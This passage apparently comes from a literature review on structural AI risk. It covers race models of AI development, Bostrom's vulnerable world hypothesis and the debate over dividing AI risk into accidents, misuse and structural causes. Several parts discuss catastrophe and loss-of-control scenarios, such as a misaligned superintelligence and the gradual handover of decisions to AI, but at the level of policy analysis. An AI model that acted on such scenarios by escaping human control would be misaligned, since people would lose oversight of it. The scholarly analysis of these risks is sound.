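*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single choice with many rounds of development, and the calculating players with a simulated population whose members copy whoever is doing well. Some developers are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others start out safe and then repeat whatever their rival did in the previous round. Unsafe developers work faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

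When the final prize is near, it is much larger than any income along the way. Suppose unsafe development is *v* times as fast as safe development but has a probability *p* of a setback that loses the prize. Two unsafe developers reach the prize *v* times sooner than two safe ones, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *p*. They are better off being safe if (1 − *p*)*v* is less than 1, or *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But an unsafe developer competing with a safe one can take the whole prize, so safe behavior spreads through the population only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*).

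If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, developers would be better off if they all worked safely, but unsafe behavior spreads anyway, so regulation would help. Above 78 percent, developers work safely without regulation. Below 33 percent, taking risks benefits the group. When the prize is distant, developers usually work safely, and can even be more cautious than is good for them.

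Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know how close the prize is before acting, and should encourage risk-taking in some conditions. But they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff. If a setback also hurt customers or bystanders, safety would be worth requiring at lower levels of risk, so their advice to encourage risk-taking doesn't apply to technologies that endanger the public.

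*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a cautious version, or deploy a stronger version that it understands less well. A tie is the most dangerous position in the 2013 model with public information, but here it can be safer than a gap. Level rivals may both prefer to wait for a version that is powerful and safe, while a capable state that has fallen behind and hates to lose will gamble on the version it has. If the state that is behind is weak or enmity is moderate, it holds back until it catches up, which makes a tie riskier than a gap.

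*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern among human players, who chose the unsafe option more often when they were losing. They also responded to their opponent's last move. Because the game was stylized, the result is evidence of how people react to competition in general, but little evidence of how an AI company would.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In an invented example, a weapon has a 30 percent chance of causing a shared disaster, so both states leave it unused. If research cuts the chance to 10 percent, one state may deploy it, and the overall risk rises from zero to 10 percent. This is less of a worry between bitter enemies, who may already be using their most dangerous technology, in which case any improvement makes them safer.

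*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the most developed treatment of time. In its model, two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research, rises at a fixed rate *g*, which is between 0 and 1. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's does.

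If both firms slow from full speed to the pace of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the rate of disaster from racing is lower than that, racing is the only equilibrium. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because the rival's advance continues to reduce its profits. When the rate of disaster is higher than (1 − *g*)*α*, both firms always racing is no longer an equilibrium, and only restraint is.

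Between the two levels, both racing and restraint are equilibria. If *g* is one half, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, this range runs from 0.5 to 1. The game in this range resembles the stag hunt described earlier, since each firm will hold back if it expects the other to. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favor restraint.

Information can make firms more cautious in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the threat of a response helps restrain both. In the 2013 model, knowing more only helps teams learn when to cut corners. If firms see each other's progress only when a product comes out, one can cheat and build a lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle range of risk, a long enough delay in seeing a rival's progress makes restraint impossible to sustain. The advice that ignorance is safest therefore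 depends on teams having no chance to react.

### Agreements and the case for a pause

Bostrom's windfall clause is a promise to share enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that adding the clause to the 2013 model has the same effect on the race as reducing enmity, because the loser no longer loses everything.

Suppose two firms with an enmity of 1 each pledge to give two thirds of the prize to good causes if they win, and value money spent that way half as much as money they keep. Both firms then value the donations at one third of the prize, and the winner also keeps one third. Losing is now half as good as winning, so enmity is effectively 0.5. With *µ* at 1 and public information, the risk of disaster falls from 0.67 to 0.42, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.29.

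Bova and colleagues find that firms have the most to gain from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous. The pledge they study takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to commit first. Their result still depends on the winner keeping its word, and a firm that has just built the most powerful technology in the world might be able to ignore the courts.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leading state shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, because each side does better by keeping it.

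*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether self-interest alone could lead states to stop racing. It models two states that can either race toward superintelligence, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*. As in the work on luck, the state that is ahead is more likely, but not certain, to win.

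Take two equally capable states, with *W* at 1 and fairly little luck (a setting of 0.1 in their model). Their formulas then give these results:

- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times what a safe win is worth, both states race.
- If it costs between 1.6 and 8.9 times as much, each state pauses if it expects the other to, and races otherwise.
- If it costs more than 8.9 times as much, each state pauses whatever the other does.

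If one state has a lead of 0.2, there is also a range, from about 1.4 to 3.6, in which it pauses and the other races to overtake it. Reducing the winner's advantage or adding luck makes a pause easier to sustain.

The 2013 model already allows catastrophe to be worse than defeat, although Roussel and colleagues present this option as a departure from it. If their payoffs are rescaled so that catastrophe counts as 0, enmity equals *W*/(1 + *C*), so a catastrophe cost of 1 with *W* at 1 is an enmity of 0.5. Their new outcomes seem to come mostly from the all-or-nothing choice between racing and pausing. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who include luck but let states choose any level of safety, find only one equilibrium in each of their basic cases.

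*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic result. If a rival's disaster would ruin a state just as surely as its own, waiting gives the state no protection, and the shared catastrophe no longer affects the choice between moving first and waiting. The same effect explains the wide middle range in the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, in which a state needs far more fear of catastrophe to pause alone than to keep up a pause that its rival has already joined. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the gains from winning may be smaller than supporters of a race believe and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

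In the model by Roussel and colleagues, when both states "pause", one of them still wins, with no risk of catastrophe. This is closer to careful development by both sides than to a ban on superintelligence. It assumes, as the 2013 model does, that anyone willing to go slowly can achieve complete safety. If that is not possible, a real moratorium would mean giving up the prize for as long as it lasted, and states would need to fear catastrophe more than these thresholds suggest before they agreed to one.

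## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the semi-anarchic default condition

The race models describe how competitors behave when one dangerous technology is within reach. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, released as a working paper in 2018 and published in *Global Policy* in 2019, Bostrom asks whether a world of rival states and loosely policed individuals can survive technological progress. The paper is about technology in general and mentions AI in only a few passages, some of them footnotes. It still matters to structural pessimists because it identifies the institutional conditions they worry about and gives a way to tell a coordination failure from an ordinary accident.

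### The hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

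- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have widely varied motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

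Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers states' incomplete control within their own borders, since even well-run states don't prevent all murders. He treats both as matters of degree.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people, and more than double the share that died in the two world wars and the 1918 flu combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to justify drastic political change. He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the result is an existential catastrophe.

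Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, a civilization could survive by changing its institutions in time.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realized that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too, and no government could have removed all the metal and glass from the world. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people today, and each could act alone.

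This is a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A very destructive technology can qualify even if it is fairly hard to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions in that time, civilization would probably last only a few years.

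The Type-2 vulnerabilities do not require unusual motives. In Type-2a, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike." During the Cold War, submarines that the enemy could not find gave each superpower the means to retaliate, which discouraged both from attacking. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have come through relatively unharmed. Each side would have known this, and fear that the other would strike first could have led to war.

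In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors have reason to do a little damage, though none can do much alone. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming," in which emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Suppose some private action saves a person a small share of their income, and civilization collapses if half the world does it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became altruistic enough to resist savings of up to 2 percent, that would help only if the saving fell between the old limit and 2 percent.

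A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger that nobody means to release. In "surprising strangelets," a physics experiment starts a process that turns ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Analysis indicates that the chance of this is negligible, but the analysis could contain a mistake.

Bostrom places AI only under Type-2a. The other AI scenarios below are inferences from his definitions.

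| Type | Bostrom's example | AI scenario | Bostrom's own placement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | AI helps almost anyone make a deadly pathogen | No |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Developers race to superintelligence, or AI weapons reward whoever attacks first | Yes |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Companies gradually hand work and decisions to AI | No |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A united project builds a superintelligence that it wrongly believes to be safe | No |

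He adds a special case of Type-2a, in which rulers with AI police and robot workers kill much of their own population because they no longer need or fear it. He thinks rulers would often have less reason to do so in such a world, since the AI police could keep them in power anyway and automation would make it cheap to support everyone.

Gradual delegation to AI fits Type-2b only partly. As with emissions, each company gains by going along and does little harm on its own. But people could lose their influence while the economy boomed and nobody died, in which case neither threshold for devastation would be met. The scenario counts only under the stricter version of the hypothesis, which covers a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom thinks governments could control emissions by penalizing polluters after the fact, because the damage builds up slowly and a few cheats would not matter.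 Delegation, however, could weaken the governments that would have to impose the penalties.

### Castle Bravissimo

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Further calculations indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed them. But in 1954 American scientists miscalculated the yield of a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo. They expected about 6 megatons and no more than 8, because they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom imagines a disaster he calls "Castle Bravissimo," in which the mistake had instead been in the calculation about the atmosphere.

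Suppose the scientists had known that the bomb test carried a 1 percent risk of disaster and that ten more years of study would settle the matter. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they could have decided to test anyway for fear that Germany might not. Although nobody would have intended the disaster, Bostrom classes this case as a Type-2a vulnerability because rivalry would have pushed the leaders into a gamble they would have preferred to avoid. He reserves Type-0 for accidents that would have happened even with adequate coordination, because the parties would have mistakenly believed that the benefits outweighed the costs.

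The same accident can fall on either side of the line, as an example with invented numbers shows. If each power values the world as it is at 100 and its destruction at 0, a 1 percent risk of destruction lowers the expected value for each by 1.

- If a ten-year delay costs each power 0.5, powers that can make a binding agreement will wait.
- Without an agreement, a power that waits alone has a 20 percent chance of facing a rival with a monopoly, an outcome it values at 50. Waiting alone therefore costs it another 10, so it goes ahead. If the atmosphere ignites, the cause is a coordination failure.
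- If the delay costs each power 2, they go ahead even with an agreement. If the atmosphere ignites, the cause is bad luck.

The physics is the same in each case, but an enforceable agreement would have saved the world only in the coordination failure. In this kind of bad luck, the parties already agree but are wrong, so they need better knowledge or more caution.

Bostrom applies the idea to AI in a footnote about a leading developer that must either launch its AI before it is safe or lose its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. If it launches a misaligned system that causes a catastrophe, Bostrom's test counts this as a coordination failure, provided that coordinated developers would have waited. The test set out earlier, which assumes that every AI system does what its owner wants, instead counts competition as an amplifier, as it did in the 2013 race model.

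The two tests differ because each removes a different cause. Removing either the race or the faulty system would prevent a catastrophe that needs both, so there is little point in arguing about which was the real cause. In clearer cases the tests agree: both classify a war fought with perfectly obedient weapons as a structural catastrophe, and a united world mistakenly building a misaligned superintelligence as a technical one.

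Bostrom's test requires judging what coordinated actors would have chosen, which depends on whose preferences count. He concedes that even the strangelets example might involve some coordination failure, since the people who fund physics experiments may value scientific curiosity more than the public does, and nations compete for prestige. In AI, people who expect enormous benefits from superintelligence will accept more risk than others do, and will call fewer accidents coordination failures. There may also be no coordination problem. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, for example, if two states fear catastrophe enough, each will pause on its own.

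### Why policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, improving preventive policing and strengthening global governance.

Bostrom thinks a complete halt to invention is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He considers it more promising to slow particular technologies, and favors "differential technological development," which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as monitoring for disease outbreaks. This can give people more time to prepare, but it helps little if a danger lasts for a long time and a defense is much harder to develop.

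Changing people's motives helps most when only a few actors matter. The ability to launch a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing motives helps least when mass destruction is easy (Type-1 risk), because a handful of people might be enough to cause it. Bostrom calls the people who would be willing to do so the "apocalyptic residual". He estimates that halving their number would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows even roughly how many of them it would take to devastate the world. Suppose there are 10,000 such people, and the number needed is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000, so that it is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. Halving the group would then reduce the risk by only about 7.5 percent.

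That leaves the two gaps in government. Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon," in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software monitors the feeds and alerts human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. The tag's name is deliberately Orwellian, to remind readers how such a system could be used.

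Policing citizens would not by itself stop a government from launching a safe first strike. Bostrom suspects that more domestic control could make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars have relied on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. An effective global authority could ban the weapon that makes such a strike possible and inspect every country. Some dangers would need both kinds of control. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every country would have to police its citizens, and a global authority would have to compel any country that refused.

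Bostrom thinks waiting for a clear warning could be fatal, because a vulnerability could be used within days or hours of its discovery, too soon to build a surveillance system or negotiate a treaty. He suggests that a state could build the surveillance capacity in advance and leave most of it unused, but admits that this would make it easier for a later government to become totalitarian.

Bostrom argues that the possibility of a vulnerable world is a reason to build the Panopticon or a world government, and that this reason gets stronger as the hypothesis becomes more probable, but he does not conclude that the world should build either. He acknowledges that surveillance could help despots stay in power and that a captured world government might never allow a better system to emerge. Neither remedy would help much against a true Type-0 accident, because the coordinated authorities would themselves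 choose to go ahead.

### Whether the world is vulnerable

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis," which holds that even without better governance, humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its extinction nearly inevitable. Nielsen takes the vulnerable world seriously but doubts that anyone can test either hypothesis in the usual way, since both concern all possible future technologies. People therefore rely on intuitions from their own fields, which differ greatly between, for example, economists and security experts.

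A long record of safe inventions is weak evidence that future ones will be safe. Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of coated magnesium grains. Fire would be almost unknown there, but once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole planet alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. Even if the chemistry works, the example gives no estimate of how likely Earth is to have a similar undiscovered danger.

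In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, one of several replies in *Global Policy*, the astronomer Ćirković objects that the urn makes invention look random. He would map possible technologies in advance, as strategy games do with a "tech tree," so that people could leave the black balls in the urn. Bostrom allows for some foresight, since differential development depends on it, but foresight is difficult even for experts. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Ćirković answers that people have often called a task impossible only decades before someone did it.

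*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more optimistic objection. If every dangerous technology has an antidote, as viruses have vaccines, faster progress could be safer because it shortens the wait for the antidote. Defenders of Bostrom reply that deploying an antidote takes much longer than discovering it, because a vaccine has to reach billions of people while an attacker needs to release a virus only once.

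The Cold War is the best historical evidence on whether semi-anarchic states can handle very dangerous technologies, and scholars disagree about what it shows. The superpowers never fought a nuclear war, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom cites one estimate that the chance of avoiding nuclear war was below 50 percent, but also notes that prominent scholars such as Kenneth Waltz think the danger was always low. If Waltz is right, semi-anarchic states can handle at least some of these technologies.

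### Whether the cure would be worse

Other critics on the forum doubt that many people want to cause a global catastrophe, and point out that those who do may be incompetent. They argue that universal surveillance would discourage unusual ideas, make governments complacent about other defenses and invite abuse. Defenders answer that existing surveillance may partly explain why so few attacks succeed, and that the other types of vulnerability do not require anyone to want destruction.

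Ćirković thinks surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Repression could create more people like her, which would seem to justify more repression. He therefore recommends opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalizing their followers. Bostrom's arithmetic weakens both the objection and the recommendation, because if halving the residual changes the risk only slightly, doubling it should not change it much either.

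The greater danger from surveillance is that its controllers might abuse their power. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global government strong enough to prevent catastrophes would have reasons to hold on to its power and might cause catastrophes itself, so creating one would probably raise existential risk. Defenders say emergency powers could be temporary, but the post argues that they are very hard to take back. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry that policies meant to safeguard humanity may instead globalize power. Ćirković thinks they misread Bostrom, whose proposed measures become more intrusive only as the threat grows. That defense assumes that whoever measures the threat is honest and competent. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, warns that treating such threats as national security matters could make them worse, and proposes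 a security policy that protects humanity as a whole.

Nielsen asks whether people could design surveillance that detects catastrophic plans while protecting liberty at least as well as today's laws do. He calls this goal "provably beneficial surveillance" and thinks surveillance can be improved, because past systems mostly served the regimes that ran them and faced little outside oversight or competition. He also wants markets to reward safer technology, perhaps through a tax on dangerous AI. This would address companies that cut corners on safety more directly than surveillance of private citizens would.

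Most of the dispute over surveillance concerns Type-1 vulnerabilities, but the structural argument about AI rests on Type-2 vulnerabilities, where ordinary ambition and fear are enough to cause disaster. Rival AI developers are far fewer and easier to find than lone terrorists, so inspecting them would not require everyone to wear a camera. The objections to a powerful global authority still apply if the developers are in rival states.

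*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks the narrower question of how little intervention in other countries would keep the world stable, and gives AI-enabled surveillance as an example. It suggests that if a US national project built superintelligence, the government could leave the question to the superintelligent systems, though it would first need to know that they were aligned. But the agenda warns that racing through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, would leave time to solve only the easiest safety problems.

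## Accidents, misuse and structure

Bostrom's hypothesis concerns technology in general. In the late 2010s, most people who worked on AI policy sorted the harms that AI in particular might do under two headings. "Misuse" covered unethical uses of AI, usually malicious, such as faking a politician's voice or steering a small bomb to its target. "Accident" covered unintended behavior by AI systems, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and crashing.

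To prevent misuse, researchers could review findings before publishing them, and governments could restrict access to powerful tools. To prevent accidents, engineers could make systems sturdier and easier to inspect. In February 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe, two political scientists linked to Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, argued on the website Lawfare that dividing risks into misuse and accidents missed harms that involve neither a malicious actor nor a malfunction.

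### The last step in the causal chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that classifying AI risks as accidents or misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm, where a person misuses the technology or a system goes wrong. Policy then concentrates on that step, through ethics guidelines, bans on obviously dangerous products and punishment for culprits. This agent-centric framing attributes a harm to one culprit, whether a malicious user, a careless engineer or a misaligned system.

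Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railways of 1914 to illustrate what the division into accidents and misuse misses. European states moved their armies by train on interlocking timetables, which forced governments to decide about mobilization quickly and all at once. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a world war, even though many of the decisions were defensive. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. If the interpretation is right, the railways contributed to the war while running as their operators intended.

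Structural risk comes from the incentives and environment in which AI is built and used, which AI in turn reshapes. To tell when a structural explanation is needed, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the danger would fall much if one agent behaved differently, for example if a would-be attacker lost the motive to attack or an engineer took more care. If the danger would stay about the same, the situation deserves more attention than the individual. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

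An example with invented numbers shows that the answer is a matter of degree. Suppose 20 firms each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster this year. The chance of at least one disaster is then 18.2 percent. If one firm becomes perfectly safe, the chance falls only to 17.4 percent. If that firm's customers move to its rivals and the risk moves with them, the chance stays at 18.2 percent. If the industry had only one firm, the same reform would remove the danger.

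Structural risk and coordination failure overlap but are different. The testing dilemma described earlier is a textbook coordination failure, yet one agent's behavior matters a great deal, because one firm could halve the accident risk by testing. Conversely, a company that keeps its human translators does little for translators in general if its competitors switch to AI. The threat to translators' jobs is structural, but the companies might not want an agreement to prevent it, because they and their customers may gain from the switch.

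### AI's effect on structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's first question is whether AI could change conditions in ways that push even competent, well-meaning leaders into harmful or risky choices. Their main example resembles Bostrom's "safe first strike." AI might help a rival analyze sensor data well enough to find a state's second-strike forces, the missiles and submarines the state would use to retaliate. A state that feared losing them would be under pressure to escalate first.

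The resulting war need not involve any autonomous weapons, and it could happen even if the tracking software worked perfectly and every AI system did what its owner wanted. A calmer leader might get the country through one crisis, but the pressure would return in the next. A verified agreement to leave each other's submarines alone might prevent the war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible the scenario is.

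They see a similar danger in cyber operations. States already feel pressure to break into one another's networks before a conflict starts, and their targets may struggle to tell a defensive intrusion from preparation for an attack. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, that pressure will grow. AI could also do economic and social harm by changing incentives. It could favor the largest companies if returns to scale are high, make it cheaper to replace workers with machines, and make personal data easier to collect and sell.

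Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest several questions to ask about any new technology, including whether it blurs the line between attack and defense, whether it spreads easily, whether it forces a choice between safety and performance, and whether it makes competition look more like a winner-take-all contest. The last two correspond roughly to *µ* and enmity in the 2013 race model.

### Structure's effect on AI

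The other question is whether existing institutions and incentives cause harms that at first look like accidents or misuse. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators initially blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

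The one-agent test gives an awkward answer here, because this crash would probably not have happened if the engineers had left the brake on. The structural explanation works better for crashes in general, since other engineers under the same pressure would be tempted to make the same choice, though one case can't show how many would do so. Zwetsloot and Dafoe claim only that career and market pressures raised the risk, and they accept that more or better engineers might also have helped. The case supports the idea that competition increases the danger from faulty systems, but it does not show that competition is dangerous when the systems work.

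Legislatures, agencies and courts can change such incentives within a country through regulation and liability, though regulators often lack money and expertise. No authority can do the same between countries. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents, but thought the United States might adopt them anyway if its adversaries gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed."

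Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore want social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists in AI policy, and want work on international norms to begin early. Such norms require agreement on how to define the problem and where to draw lines, ways to monitor compliance, and credible punishments. As evidence that rivals can sometimes manage this, they cite the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002.

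### An earlier name for the idea

Dafoe (2018) had already drawn the distinction under another name. *AI Governance*, his research agenda for the new field, contrasts "AI accident risks," which arise from one intentionally designed system, with "AI systemic risks," which emerge when many agents compete and cooperate. His example is an inadvertent nuclear war, which could happen if AI shifted the strategic balance faster than states could develop the understanding, norms and institutions to cope. He explicitly separates this from both accident and misuse.

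The agenda's introduction lists four sources of catastrophe. The first is superhuman AI that is not fully aligned with human values, which Dafoe thinks is much more likely if laboratories and countries race. The others are entrenched totalitarianism, war between great powers, and an erosion of values as everyone keeps having to choose between what they care about and what keeps them competitive. None of these three requires a misaligned system, and the last closely resembles Bostrom's fear about a multipolar world.

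Dafoe describes all four as externalities and argues that the right institutions would be nearly both necessary and sufficient to deal with them. Without such institutions, he thinks, only "a technical miracle" might be enough. This is one of the strongest statements of the structural view from the period. Technical pessimists could accept his claim only if the right institutions included one able to stop the development of superintelligence until someone knew how to align it.

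In slides from a talk posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Dafoe credited the term "structural risks" to Zwetsloot and himself. He listed eight structural sources of risk, including competitive incentives. Some of the others, such as AI being highly technical and fast-moving, would make almost any policy problem harder. In a later essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, he observed that most people who worried about superintelligence still thought mainly in terms of misuse or accidents.

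### A category or a perspective

As the term spread, people began asking what share of existential risk from AI was structural. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argue that this question makes little sense, because structure is mainly a perspective that people can take on any risk. They suggest asking instead how much a particular danger depends on incentives, and how much changing those incentives could reduce it. Someone could still define a category of risks whose structural causes are especially important, but they warn that its boundaries would be vague.

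Researchers under pressure to publish may release language models that other people use for mass misinformation. This is misuse, but the publishing incentives helped cause it. The Uber crash was partly an accident and partly a result of competition. Clarke and Whittlestone call cases like these AI risks with structural causes, and distinguish them from "non-AI" risks that AI helps to cause, such as a nuclear war that starts because AI has exposed a country's missiles. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse.

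In a later comment under the post, one of the two authors preferred a simpler account, in which things go wrong because of malintent, incompetence or incentives, and often a complicated mixture of all three. One could call a risk structural when it comes "mostly" from incentives, but the author points out that nobody knows what "mostly" means.

Treating structure as a perspective settles the dispute over boundaries, but it does not establish the claim structural pessimists most need, that competition is a separate route to catastrophe. To support that claim, they must point to cases that require neither malice nor incompetence. Clarke and Whittlestone identify some, including the loss of secure second-strike forces and scenarios in which competent, well-meaning people hand over control to AI step by step to stay competitive. They add that the avalanche comparison expresses essentially the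 same idea as Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes.

Some figures suggest that accidents and misuse do not cover all AI risks. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks described in other documents, classifies 35 percent of its entries as intentional, 35 percent as unintentional and 30 percent as "other." The last group provides little evidence about structural risks, since an entry could be there simply because its source left intent open.

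Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, attempts a more precise classification. It has three parts:

- *Antecedent structural causes* exist before the harmful system does. Norms of open sharing, for example, may lead developers to release a powerful model whose safeguards others can remove.
- *Antecedent AI system causes* begin with the technology. Kilian's examples include social media algorithms that may push users toward extreme content, and a drug-discovery system that people repurposed to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons in under six hours.
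- *Deleterious feedback loops* strengthen themselves. American distrust of China contributed to limits on chip exports, which encouraged China to make its own chips and intensified the rivalry.

Kilian builds on the two groups that Clarke and Whittlestone describe and adds a third, feedback loops, because he thinks they are especially dangerous. He traces all three to trust, power and incentives, and maps how each operates on individuals, organizations, states and the world.

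The classification helps policymakers see where to intervene, since a government can change a norm, restrict a technology or try to interrupt a cycle. It is less useful for deciding whether a harm is structural. The chemical-weapons case, for example, would count as misuse under the old scheme. Kilian also says that all structural risks involve feedback loops, so the last class isn't separate from the others. He concedes that sorting risks by what came first is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem" and that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective.

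### Whether "accident" excuses anyone

Krueger, who wrote the 2020 research agenda with Critch, has a more basic objection to dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argues that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and ignore the externalities, which he thinks happens by default with any such technology that governments don't regulate.

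He expects fairly selfish people to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit, and he thinks neither "misuse" nor "accident" describes this well. "Misuse" suggests a supervillain, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. "Accident" suggests something unforeseeable, which excuses people who should have known better.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that calling something an accident doesn't rule out blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it implies that no particular person or organization was at fault. Krueger conceded that this was a good point about rhetoric. He still thought structural risk was often the better description, because talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, even though incentives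 will keep pushing them to be less careful.

Blaming a company is compatible with changing its incentives. When a court holds a manufacturer liable for a crash, its rivals become more careful too. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post also notes that the law distinguishes more than two kinds of fault: intending a harm, knowing it will be a side effect, knowing it might happen, failing to notice an obvious danger, and causing harm the person could not reasonably have been expected to foresee. Krueger's reckless developers would fall somewhere in the middle.

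Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended a narrower use of the distinction between accident and misuse. Newcomers often assume that people who warn about AI killing everyone mean that a bad person will order it to, so Byrnes found it useful to have a word for cases where the people who turned the system on didn't want that outcome. But he agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse do not cover everything. If two countries used advanced AI to fight a war and humanity died in the crossfire, the systems might have done what their designers intended, and neither country would necessarily count as a bad actor.

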